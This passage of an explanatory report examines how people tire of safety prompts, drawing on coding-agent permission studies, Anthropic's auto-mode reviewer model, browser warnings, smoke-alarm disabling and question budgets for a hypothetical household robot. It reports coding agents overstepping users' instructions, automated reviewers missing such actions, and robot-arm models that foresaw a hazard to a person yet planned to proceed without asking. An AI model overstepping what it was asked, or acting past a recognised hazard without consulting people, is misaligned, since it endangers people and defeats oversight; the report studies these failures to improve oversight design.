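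### One planted command

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

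| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check, catching only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

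About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, and about 5% refused it after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue within the session may explain some of that drop, but it can't be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

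The artificial setting probably made some difference. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviewed laboratory studies of browser security warnings and found reasons to think they exaggerate carelessness. In one, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers likewise had none of their own work at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The refusal rate on people's own projects may well be higher than 13.6%, but even if it were three times as high, most dangerous commands would get through.

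The drop from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report assigning session lengths at random. People who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so the testers who saw the dangerous command late may have been more careless from the start. Testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts also had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

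Older experiments suggest that repetition is one reason people overlook what a prompt says. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, describes a 2014 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that varied how often people saw a dialog message. Showing it more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in the message to about a third. In a related 2013 experiment, after many rapid repetitions, only 14% immediately noticed that the content had changed.

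Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the test while announcing that auto mode would become the default for many users. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. It also doesn't say how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through (Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article).

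Auto mode also did better in the company's comparison of real sessions, but that comparison has other problems. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A language model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

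### Browser warnings and habituation

Akhawe and Felt studied how people responded to more than 25 million warnings during everyday use of Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. Users clicked through only 9–23% of warnings about malicious software or fraudulent sites. For warnings about a site's security certificate, they did so 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

People heeded browser warnings that were nearly always right far more often than those that harmless but badly configured sites could trigger. The warnings also filled the page and discouraged people from continuing, unlike a household robot's question such as "May I move the lamp?"

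Part of the difference between the two browsers arises because Firefox, by default, remembered a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. Chrome would record that the person ignored 90% of warnings, and Firefox would record 50% for the same behaviour. A robot that asks about the same lamp every evening would likewise record a very high approval rate, whether or not people still read the question. Chrome's repeated warnings may also have made people less attentive. Of those who went past its certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds.

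*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. That drop alone isn't cause for alarm, since a familiar warning probably takes less effort to recognise even when the viewer still means to obey it.

Vance and colleagues followed people for longer and also measured what they did. In the first of two experiments, they combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week and recovered only partly overnight. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and became less likely to follow the permission warnings they saw. In both experiments, the decline was smaller for warnings that kept changing their appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying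 Attention to Notifications* (2018) says the changes led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

People's attention recovered after a rest and when the warning's design changed. Both effects point to habituation rather than a calculated decision to ignore warnings, so they are some of the best evidence that habituation contributes to the problem. However, the new designs included a red background and a warning symbol, which could have made people think the danger was greater. People might also heed more warnings without getting better at judging which ones matter. For example, if a robot changed its voice every day, people might refuse more of its harmless actions as well as more of its hazardous ones.

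*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) notes that people who get used to ignoring warnings in one setting may also ignore them in similar settings. Someone who has dismissed pop-ups for years might bring that habit to a household robot, even a carefully designed one.

### Code reviewers over seven months

The longest record of people checking AI agents comes from code review, in which a programmer examines a finished change before it becomes part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people over seven months of 2025. They approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. In most of the remaining reviews, people commented without giving a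 verdict, so these figures aren't comparable with the 97% for permission prompts.

In January, the approval rate for agents' code was about seven percentage points lower than for code written by people in the same projects. By June it was about ten points higher. The gap reversed because approval of human code had fallen, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. Better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, but improvements from the agents' 2025 updates are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The code changes didn't become smaller either. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but their growing trust could still be justified if they had learned which tasks an agent does well and which parts of its code need checking, instead of becoming habituated.

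The study did not measure code quality, so it can't show whether the reviewers were right to relax. Counting the faults later found in approved changes would help. If faults per approved change stayed level or fell while comments declined, the reviewers were probably right. A household robot's maker would need the same kind of record, including near misses.

Claude Code users also check each step less often as they gain experience. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, by Resilient Cyber, summarises an Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Resilient Cyber concludes that experienced users had deliberately moved from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in.

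That is plausible, although an agent that runs without prompts probably does more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions are also those the tool has served well. In a kitchen, this way of supervising works only if somebody is watching and has time to act. A pitcher can fall within a second of the cable going tight.

### Asking about a whole plan

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people might pay more attention to a robot that asked about a whole chore. It could say, "I'll put the lamp on the shelf, take the pitcher to the sink and wipe the table." Someone who wants the lamp left where it is would have an ordinary reason to listen and object. People would reject plans far more often than hazards arose, so they would get regular practice in saying no.

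Plans can also reveal dangers that no single step shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. A cleaning plan that listed bleach and descaler for the same sink would at least let the user see both together.

Suppose the invented robot's 200 daily actions make up ten chores of 20 actions each, and it asks the person to approve a plan for each chore. It still asks ten questions a day, and about 1 plan in 500 contains a hazardous action, close to the rate of 1 in 556 when it asks about single actions. But the plans include every hazardous action, even those the robot doesn't suspect. The drawback is that the person has to find one bad step among 20, perhaps before anything in the scene looks wrong.

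Anthropic put its dangerous command in a prompt about a single action, so the test doesn't show whether people would have spotted it in a plan. Most of the 39% may have been disagreements about how to write the software. People who object to the shelf for the lamp could easily overlook the cable, just as people in the luggage searches missed the rare gun while looking for the common water bottle.

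A robot would also have to stick to the approved plan and ask again if the room changed before it finished. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of only at the end. For a robot, the natural points are just before steps it can't undo, but it has to know which steps those are.

### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that removes most of the prompts. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because people can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. A second model checks riskier actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged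 actions. If the model blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the question goes to the user.

On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2.9 for the first stage and 3.6 for both together, so the extra reasoning made the system better at distinguishing overstepping from harmless actions, as well as less likely to flag actions overall. These sensitivity estimates are rough because they rely on only 52 overstepping actions.

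At the final rates, a second model would needlessly block just under one of the hypothetical robot's actions a day and let a hazard through about every 294 days. If the robot instead asked its owner about 90% of hazards and the owner refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, a hazard would get through about every 57 days.

Those rates may not carry over to hazards that look routine. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated reviewers in three products on vague requests, such as one to delete old files without saying whose. The reviewers approved 54–93% of the actions that went beyond the intent the test assigned to the user. Claude Code's reviewer approved the smallest share, but it blocked 46% of these actions and 37% of the permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them.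 Stronger models did not reliably help.

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had shown it. When the researchers stated the rules, the reviewers missed 8–26% of these actions, and the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs.

The difference from Anthropic's 89% makes sense because its testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while Yang and colleagues used a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks in which the danger depended on unstated facts. Unlisted hazards at home are more like those in the benchmark. A family may know that the pitcher has a cracked handle or that the shelf is loose, but a second model has this information only if someone has supplied it or its cameras show it. Families can set some rules in advance, such as never moving anything near the baby's cot, but only for dangers they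 have thought of.

A designer could keep the person involved and use the second model only to remove harmless questions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with people outside the software industry, who resemble robot owners more than programmers do. They supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out, which included all seven overreaching ones, and blocked 53.9% of them. Removing eight harmless prompts did not make people noticeably more careful, although an 11-minute session may be too short for fewer prompts to help.

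A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. The other two groups did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because the descriptions were in plain language and more than a third of the day's actions were excessive. Some of the excessive actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, were so mild that approving them hardly counts as a failure.

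Anthropic has since extended auto mode, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default mode on every plan. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. High-stakes tasks are harder to separate from others in a household, since lifting a lamp can be either.

For a robot, the second model would also need information that the first one lacks. If both use the same camera image, both will miss the cable behind the pitcher. A separate camera would help, as would a force sensor in the arm that detects resistance when the robot lifts the lamp a centimetre. The second model would also have to respond quickly, because telling a robot to "find another way" is little help once it is holding a pot of hot water.

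Software actions are much easier to undo than physical ones. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares automated reviewers in a test environment that rolls back any command they block, but a scald cannot be undone. Reviewers can also misjudge how much harm an action could do. In one run by Yang and colleagues with the rules stated, the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but still approved 16 of them, nearly always citing small or reversible effects. A robot's reviewer that reasoned this way would probably approve moving the lamp, because a lamp is easy to put back.

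## Alarms and assistants that people disable at home

Someone who switches off a robot's questions loses every later warning, including any that would have been correct, whereas someone who approves one question without reading it may still read the next. Smoke alarms provide the best evidence on how often people disable warnings at home, because researchers can visit, test the alarm and check for the battery. Some researchers have followed the same homes for years, far longer than any of the user studies with robots.

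### Two kinds of smoke alarm

Ionisation smoke alarms are good at detecting the small particles from flaming fires, but cooking produces such particles too. Photoelectric alarms tend to respond faster to smouldering fires and are less likely to sound during cooking. Both types detect fires but produce different numbers of nuisance alarms, so comparing them gives some idea of how nuisance alarms affect whether people keep an alarm working.

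Mueller, Sidman and colleagues installed either ionisation or photoelectric smoke alarms in 761 low- to middle-income households in King County, Washington, for *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (2008). After nine months, 20% of the ionisation alarms didn't work, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. At 15 months, ionisation alarms were 2.7 times as likely to have stopped working or gone missing (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.1). The most common fault in both types was a disconnected or missing battery. Residents who had removed or disconnected a battery most often blamed nuisance alarms, according to the University of Washington's *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008).

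At nine months, 80% of the ionisation alarms could still sound, compared with 95% of the photoelectric ones. To protect as many homes as the photoelectric alarms, working ionisation alarms would have to give a useful warning in about 1.19 times as many fires. The same correction applies to household robots. If a robot asks about 90% of hazardous actions when its questions are switched on, but a fifth of families have switched them off, it asks about only 72% of hazardous actions across all homes.

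An earlier study, *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000), found a similar gap. It compared 65 homes in two Inupiat villages that received ionisation alarms with 58 homes in two other villages that received photoelectric ones. After six months, the homes with ionisation alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms. In the 104 homes the researchers could contact, 11 ionisation alarms (19%) were disconnected, compared with two photoelectric alarms (4%). About four in five of the contacted households with ionisation alarms had therefore left them connected, despite the false alarms. The researchers didn't assign alarms at random, and with only two villages in each group, local differences could explain part of the result.

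The longest trial found a smaller difference. Yang, Jones and colleagues, in *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (2011), tested the alarm nearest the kitchen in 628 rural Iowa homes, 42 months after installation. They found that 80.0% of the ionisation alarms worked, compared with 86.4% of the photoelectric ones. Alarms with a reported nuisance alarm in the past year had about half the odds of working compared with those without one. But adjusting for those reports reduced the estimated effect of alarm type by only a little over 15%, leaving most of it unexplained. The reports may have missed many nuisance alarms, because an alarm that somebody disconnected two years earlier couldn't have sounded in the past year.

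Peek-Asa, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Smoke Alarm and Battery Function 42 Months After Installation*, examined all 1,898 alarms in the same trial. Of those with reported nuisance alarms, 30.7% didn't work, compared with 16.9% of the rest. The difference is large, but nuisance alarms were uncommon, and 293 of the 343 alarms that had stopped working had no reported nuisance alarm. If alarms with reported nuisance alarms had failed at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 22 fewer failures, or 7% of all failures. Many alarms probably stopped working because nobody replaced a battery.

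### Fires in which the alarm stayed silent

*Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) estimates that from 2012 to 2016 American fire departments attended 25,700 reported home fires a year in which an alarm should have sounded but didn't. These fires killed about 440 people a year. A missing or disconnected battery accounted for 43% of the alarm failures, and a dead battery for another 25%. Homes where an alarm failed to operate accounted for 17% of home fire deaths in that period and 16% in 2018–2022, according to the Alaska Department of Public Safety's *Smoke Alarm Reminder*.

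English figures seem to show far less disabling. In the year to March 2026, an alarm was present but failed to operate in 19% of the home fires that fire services attended, according to the UK housing ministry's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (MHCLG, 2026). A missing battery caused only 1.8% of those failures, and some other act that prevented the alarm from working caused 2.6%. Among failures in fires with casualties, the shares were 7.2% and 13%.

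Much of the gap between the countries comes from what they count. In England, 66% of the failures were fires whose smoke never reached the detector or that started outside the area it covered, while the American figures include only fires large enough to set off the alarm. Another 24% had other or unknown reasons. Missing batteries and other deliberate or careless acts account for about 44% of the remaining tenth, similar to the American share for missing and disconnected batteries.

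People also ignore alarms that work. Ahrens cites English figures for 2013–2018, when alarms sounded without alerting anyone in 11–12% of home fires. Occupants didn't respond in 13% of those cases, or about 1.5% of all home fires, compared with roughly 0.8% in the latest year for missing batteries and other acts that stopped the alarm. The figures don't establish that ignoring alarms is a bigger problem than disabling them, because they cover different years and some of the people who didn't respond may have been asleep or unable to move. But they suggest that only preventing people from disabling alarms would leave much of the problem unsolved.

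### Why people take the battery out

People can think a safety device is important and still disable it. For the *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), commissioned by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, interviewers visited 1,060 American households and tested 1,314 alarms. About 90% of households called smoke alarms extremely necessary. Yet 4% of the tested alarms had no battery, 9% needed a new one, and another 9% didn't work even with power restored.

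The survey also asked the 85 households that doubted whether all their smoke alarms worked why one might not be working. About 27% said they had deliberately disabled one. Of the 12 households that had disconnected an alarm, four called it a nuisance and five said it no longer worked. Of the nine that had taken a battery out, six said it was dead and four said the alarm wouldn't stop chirping. People could give several reasons, and the numbers are very small. The survey may also have missed many disabled alarms, because only about 7% of attempted contacts led to a completed interview, and people who had disabled an alarm may not have wanted an inspector in the house.

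The chirp is a warning about the alarm itself. Ahrens notes that being woken by one can lead even safety-minded people to disable the alarm. A robot will give similar messages about itself, such as a request to clean its camera. If these use the same voice and settings as its questions about danger, a family tired of hearing about the camera may turn off both.

Some alarms that people find annoying are also useful. In a 2010 poll that Ahrens describes, people whose alarm had sounded in the past year were asked to choose a single cause, and nobody chose a fire. But when they were asked yes-or-no questions about the most recent alarm, 22% said it had warned them of something that could have become a fire. A family that disconnects its alarm loses those warnings too, and may never know it missed one.

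### What a robot's maker could detect

Pulling out the battery can be the quickest way to quiet a smoke alarm that has no button to silence it temporarily. People can stop a robot's question by approving it, and many may never open the settings. But the robot would interrupt far more often. Only about a fifth of the Iowa households reported any nuisance alarms from the kitchen-area alarm in a year, while the robot in the starting example asks about ten needless questions a day. Because the first difference makes disabling less likely and the second makes it more likely, the share of disabled smoke alarms is a poor estimate of how many families would disable a robot's questions.

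A robot's owner also has more ways to do it.

| What the household does | Effect on the questions | What the maker could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Removes or covers a part, such as the speaker | Nobody hears them | A missing or blocked part, if the robot tests for it |
| Mutes the robot or its phone notifications | The robot still asks, but people may not notice | The setting, and a rise in unanswered questions |
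| Gives blanket permission, such as "you can always move lamps" | The robot stops asking about a whole kind of action | The rule, its date and every action it allowed |
| Stops using the robot | There are none, but the robot also does nothing dangerous | A fall in use, but not the reason |

Blanket permission leaves the clearest record, as Anthropic's figures on bypassed prompts showed for coding agents, but it is easy to mistake for trust. Muting is harder to interpret because an unanswered question looks the same whether the owner has turned off the sound or gone out. Owners can also miss questions without changing any setting, for example by leaving their phone face down in another room.

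A family that disconnects a smoke alarm still faces the risk of fire, but a family that stops using its robot also removes the risk of the robot causing an accident, such as pulling a pitcher off a table. Some families may only stop giving the robot chores near the stove, which could be a sensible response to questions they don't have time to answer.

The maker of an ordinary battery-powered smoke alarm has no record of whether it still works, and the household may not know either. In the CPSC survey, 16% of households that believed all their alarms worked had at least one that failed the first test. This is a good reason to prefer inspections and logs to owners' accounts when studying other devices. In a car, researchers would need to check the settings for each type of warning, because a driver may switch off lane warnings and keep collision warnings. For robot vacuums and home cameras,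 they would need to count muted notifications about danger separately from routine ones, such as those about a full dustbin.

A robot can use such records without sending them to its maker. If it detects that its speaker is covered, or that nobody has answered for three days, it can become more cautious on its own and tell everyone in the household why. This also avoids collecting a log of the family's habits, since such a log might lead some owners to disconnect the robot from the internet.

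### Hush buttons and better sensors

A hush button silences an alarm temporarily without disabling it, so nobody has to remember to put the battery back. Ahrens recommends an alarm with a hush button, or a photoelectric alarm, where an alarm has to be 10–20 feet from the stove.

The evidence that a pause button keeps alarms working is weak. A London trial included ionisation alarms with a pause button, according to its entry in the ISRCTN clinical trial registry. Peek-Asa and colleagues report that ionisation alarms did better than photoelectric ones in that trial, the opposite of the result in Washington. The pause button may have helped, but the trial took place in low-income inner-city housing, where only about half of the alarms still worked after 15 months.

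On a robot, the safety of a hush button would depend on what the robot does while it is silenced. It could continue with actions it wouldn't have asked about and postpone the rest. Before postponing an action, it would have to put down anything hot or heavy. Ten questions over a 12-hour day is one every 72 minutes, so an hour's silence at dinnertime would usually postpone one action. If the robot instead went ahead without asking, the button would turn off the safeguard at the busiest time of day.

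Fewer nuisance alarms would give people much less reason to press the button. Moving an alarm farther from the stove can sometimes reduce them without new technology. In the CPSC survey, 53% of the smoke alarms nearest the kitchen were within 10 feet of the stovetop, closer than fire-safety guidance recommends.

A less sensitive detector would also reduce nuisance alarms, but could miss real fires. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, a paper about a project in Cape Town, describes fire tests in full-scale shacks. The tests included a heat detector triggered by a rapid rise in temperature. It never went off during smouldering fires, and during flaming fires it went off only shortly before the whole room was alight, too late for people to escape unharmed.

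Ahrens describes a standard, then planned for 2020, that guards against this. To be listed by the safety-testing company UL, an alarm would have to resist false alarms from cooking smoke and still sound within three minutes when polyurethane foam burned. A similar standard for robots could limit needless questions and require robots to ask about a minimum share of staged hazards. But a robot could pass and still have stopped asking about hazards the test doesn't include.

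### Warnings that people can't turn off

Designers could also make a few warnings impossible to turn off. The usual objection is that people will find cruder ways to silence them, perhaps by covering the speaker or unplugging the whole device. Yang and colleagues raise a related worry about linked smoke alarms. One burnt dinner can set off every alarm in the house, which could lead more people to disable the system.

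Alarms wired into the mains partly test the objection, because nobody can silence them just by taking out a battery. In Ahrens's figures, battery-only alarms failed in 19% of fires large enough to trigger them, and 51% of those failures involved a missing or disconnected battery, or about 10 fires in every 100. Wired alarms failed in only 6% of such fires. Power problems silenced them in only about 3 fires in 100, even counting every missing backup battery, power cut and disconnected wire.

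People bypass wired alarms too, but apparently not often enough to cancel the benefit. The comparison is observational, and the homes differ because building codes have long required wired alarms in new construction. Fire departments also had more trouble finding out why wired alarms had failed, so the number of workarounds could be higher than recorded.

If owners can't turn off a robot's questions, some who would have disabled them will instead say yes without paying attention, which gives the robot permission to act. Alarms that can't be turned off don't have this further weakness.

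It would be safer to prevent owners from changing how the robot behaves when it has no trustworthy answer. An owner could turn off every question, but the robot would then lift things slowly, stop when it detected unexpected resistance, and refuse to carry hot liquids near a child. Some owners would find this too slow and look for a way around it too.

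## What a limit on questions does to the chance of catching a rare hazard

A designer who expects a family to tire of a robot's questions can set a question budget, which limits the number of questions per task or period or penalizes the robot for each one. The budget should lead people to read a larger share of the questions they still get, but the robot will also go ahead with some hazardous actions that it would otherwise have asked about. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether anyone listed the hazard in advance.

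### Three kinds of budget

A hard cap sets a maximum, such as three questions a day. With a fixed penalty per question, the robot asks whenever it expects the answer to be worth more than the penalty, so it asks more on days with many doubtful actions. A load-following limit depends on how much the person has dealt with recently. For example, the penalty could double after each question and fall back over the next few hours.

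How the robot applies a cap matters as much as the cap's size. The hypothetical robot from earlier sections asks about 10 of its 200 daily actions, including 90% of the hazardous ones. If a cap of three blocks every question after the third, the robot asks about only 27% of hazards. If the robot instead raises its threshold for asking until it averages three questions a day, it asks about 78% of them. On the day with the soup, the robot using the first method would have asked its three questions about the bowl, the bottle and the pan, then lifted the lamp without asking.

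A cooldown, a fixed wait after each question, has the same weakness. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines cooldowns with a budget while a robot is learning a task and can often postpone a question. At home, the robot may need to ask about the lamp ten minutes after its last question. If the invented robot's questions came at random times over a 12-hour day, a one-hour cooldown would block about 45% of them, including about 45% of those about real hazards.

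Every cap also implies a judgment about how many needless questions are as bad as one missed hazard. When the invented robot raises its threshold until it asks once a day, the least suspicious action it still asks about has roughly a 1 in 380 chance of being hazardous. If every question about a hazard prevented it, this threshold would suit a family that considers a missed hazard as bad as 380 needless questions, or about two hours of somebody's time. The equivalent figure for ten questions a day was 33 hours. It is hard to defend treating a hazard that could scald a child as no worse than two lost hours, so a cap this strict makes sense only if people answer the remaining questions much better.

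### What a cap saves

The most detailed test of caps comes from customer service. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had eight language models handle shopping, airline, retail and telecom requests for simulated users who gave details only when asked. They measured the burden on the user as an attention cost, to which each question adds 1, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. Two human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of their clear verdicts they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring. Poor questions made a conversation tiring, but the length of the questions hardly mattered.

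| Questions allowed per task | Cut in attention cost | Loss of task reward (points out of 100) | Share kept of what asking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but the figures imply that an agent that never asked anything would have kept about 72%, so the last column is a fairer measure. The first few questions were the most useful. Questions beyond the third added about half as much reward per unit of attention as the average question.

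The best cap also depended on how efficiently a model asked questions. When the researchers valued each unit of attention at three points of reward, the three most efficient models did best with a cap of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a cap of one. By the same logic, a household robot that is good at telling hazards from harmless actions should have a higher cap than one that isn't.

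These results can't show how a cap affects the chance of catching a rare hazard, because the tasks contained no such hazards and the cap exempted confirmations required by the service's rules, which are the closest thing in the test to a safety question. Average reward would barely change even if a cap caused a robot to miss hazards. If the invented robot failed every chore that included a hazardous action, its success rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with the 2.8 points the agents lost under the loosest cap.

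Zhang and colleagues also tried a reviewer that checked each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers. It reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13%, mostly by removing poor questions. But in the shopping tasks, agents with the reviewer learned fewer of the user's requirements than agents that asked equally often without it, because the reviewer mistook options listed on a product page for choices the user had already made. A score for question quality can't detect this loss, since it covers only the questions an agent asked. A robot's maker could likewise report that its questions had become much better even though the robot no longer asked about the cable.

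Too many questions can lower an agent's success even when the user never tires. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of clarifications in similar retail and airline tasks. Average success rose from about 15% with none to over 21% at a middle limit, then levelled off or fell. A limit of two brought no improvement. The researchers attribute the decline to redundant exchanges that clutter the agent's working context and distract it. Fatigue can't have caused the decline because the user was simulated, but a real person's fatigue would probably move the peak to a smaller number of questions.

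### What a price depends on

A penalty for each question is more flexible than a cap, but it works only if the robot can estimate the value of an answer. In Pathak and Krishna's repair test, a robot should ask about a failure when the chance that its own diagnosis is right falls below a threshold. The threshold is 82% when the penalty for asking is 1, 59% when it is 3 and 24% when it is 6, with an extra penalty of 10 for a wrong repair. The models couldn't apply such a rule by themselves, because their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on each model's measured accuracy instead. A designer can measure accuracy in an afternoon for common failures, but not for a hazard that turns up once in 10,000 actions.

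A robot can also identify a danger and still not ask. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) tests language models that control a robot arm in hazardous tasks and can call for human help at a penalty. In all 100 runs of one fruit-cutting task, two of the three models predicted a hazard involving a person and then planned to cut without calling for help. The third, GPT-4o, did the same in 12 runs.

In the customer-service tests, Zhang and colleagues tried a gate that compared each question's estimated value with the burden of asking it. The demand on attention stayed at about the same level as with unlimited questions, and an instruction to ask sparingly reduced it by only 16%. Only the cap reliably controlled how often the agents asked. A designer who needs a predictable number of questions therefore probably needs a cap, even if weighing each question's value against its burden would be better in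 theory.

### Models of a person who tires

A limit that adjusts to the person's load requires a model of how load affects their answers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, a system that decides case by case whether an AI or a human expert should classify an image. FALCON counts the images the expert has already judged. In its model of the expert, accuracy rises as the person warms up, stays high for a while, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and ends at 70%.

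FALCON learns to reserve the expert for hard images and to stop deferring once fatigue has made the AI more accurate than the expert. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods at every division of work between human and AI. It also worked on fatigue patterns it hadn't trained on, although these came from the same family of curves as the training patterns.

All of the experts were simulated. The researchers based the shape of the curve on psychological studies of fatigue, but they didn't measure anyone's accuracy as their workload grew. The method also relies on the AI being a reasonable substitute for a tired person. With one set of images, the AI was right 65% of the time, while the accuracy of the most tired experts dropped to 40–50%. A robot that can't see the cable can't reasonably replace even a tired person, so when the person is overloaded, the robot should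 choose a safer option than deciding alone.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied a simpler fatigue curve to permission prompts. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, and a language model scored how risky each one was. The software sent every action above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one was

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

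where n is the number of actions the reviewer has seen and C is their capacity. The reviewer is perfect up to C actions, then loses two percentage points with each further action until only a 20% chance remains.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
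|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about everything was more dangerous than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. Turan says that this follows from the assumed curve and isn't a finding about people. If the reviewer gets worse quickly enough, a result like this is almost unavoidable. The percentages apply even less to a home, because 83 of the 125 actions called for approval or blocking, whereas only 1 in 10,000 of the invented robot's actions is hazardous.

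These curves omit recovery over time, which may matter more than their shape. FALCON's expert doesn't recover during a session and recovers fully before the next. Suppose a householder has Turan's smallest capacity, 10 questions, and recovers fully every night. Ten questions a day then do no harm, and a budget achieves nothing. If the same person never recovers, they reach the 20% minimum after 50 questions. That takes five days at ten questions a day and 50 days at one a day, so the budget only delays the problem. A budget has a lasting benefit only between these extremes. Vance and colleagues found that people's attention to security warnings partly recovers overnight, which suggests that real people are between the extremes, but nobody has measured how much they recover from a robot's questions.

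Both models also assume that every question tires the person equally. In the hospital and laboratory studies, people's responses depended a good deal on how often the signal had been worth their attention. Someone who has answered ten useful questions may well be more willing to read the next one than someone who has answered three pointless ones. A load-following limit should therefore give more weight to needless questions, which the robot could identify approximately from what happened after each one.

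### One budget for risk and another for the unfamiliar

Most budgets rank all questions on one scale. The method in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), which trains robots with human help, uses two scales. The robot hands control to a person when a situation is either too unfamiliar or too risky.

The robot measures unfamiliarity by comparing several copies of its controller, each trained on a different sample of human demonstrations. If the copies disagree about what to do next, the situation is probably unlike anything in the demonstrations. To measure risk, the robot learns to estimate its chance of completing the task from its current state. The person sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software chooses each threshold so that 1% of past situations would have exceeded it.

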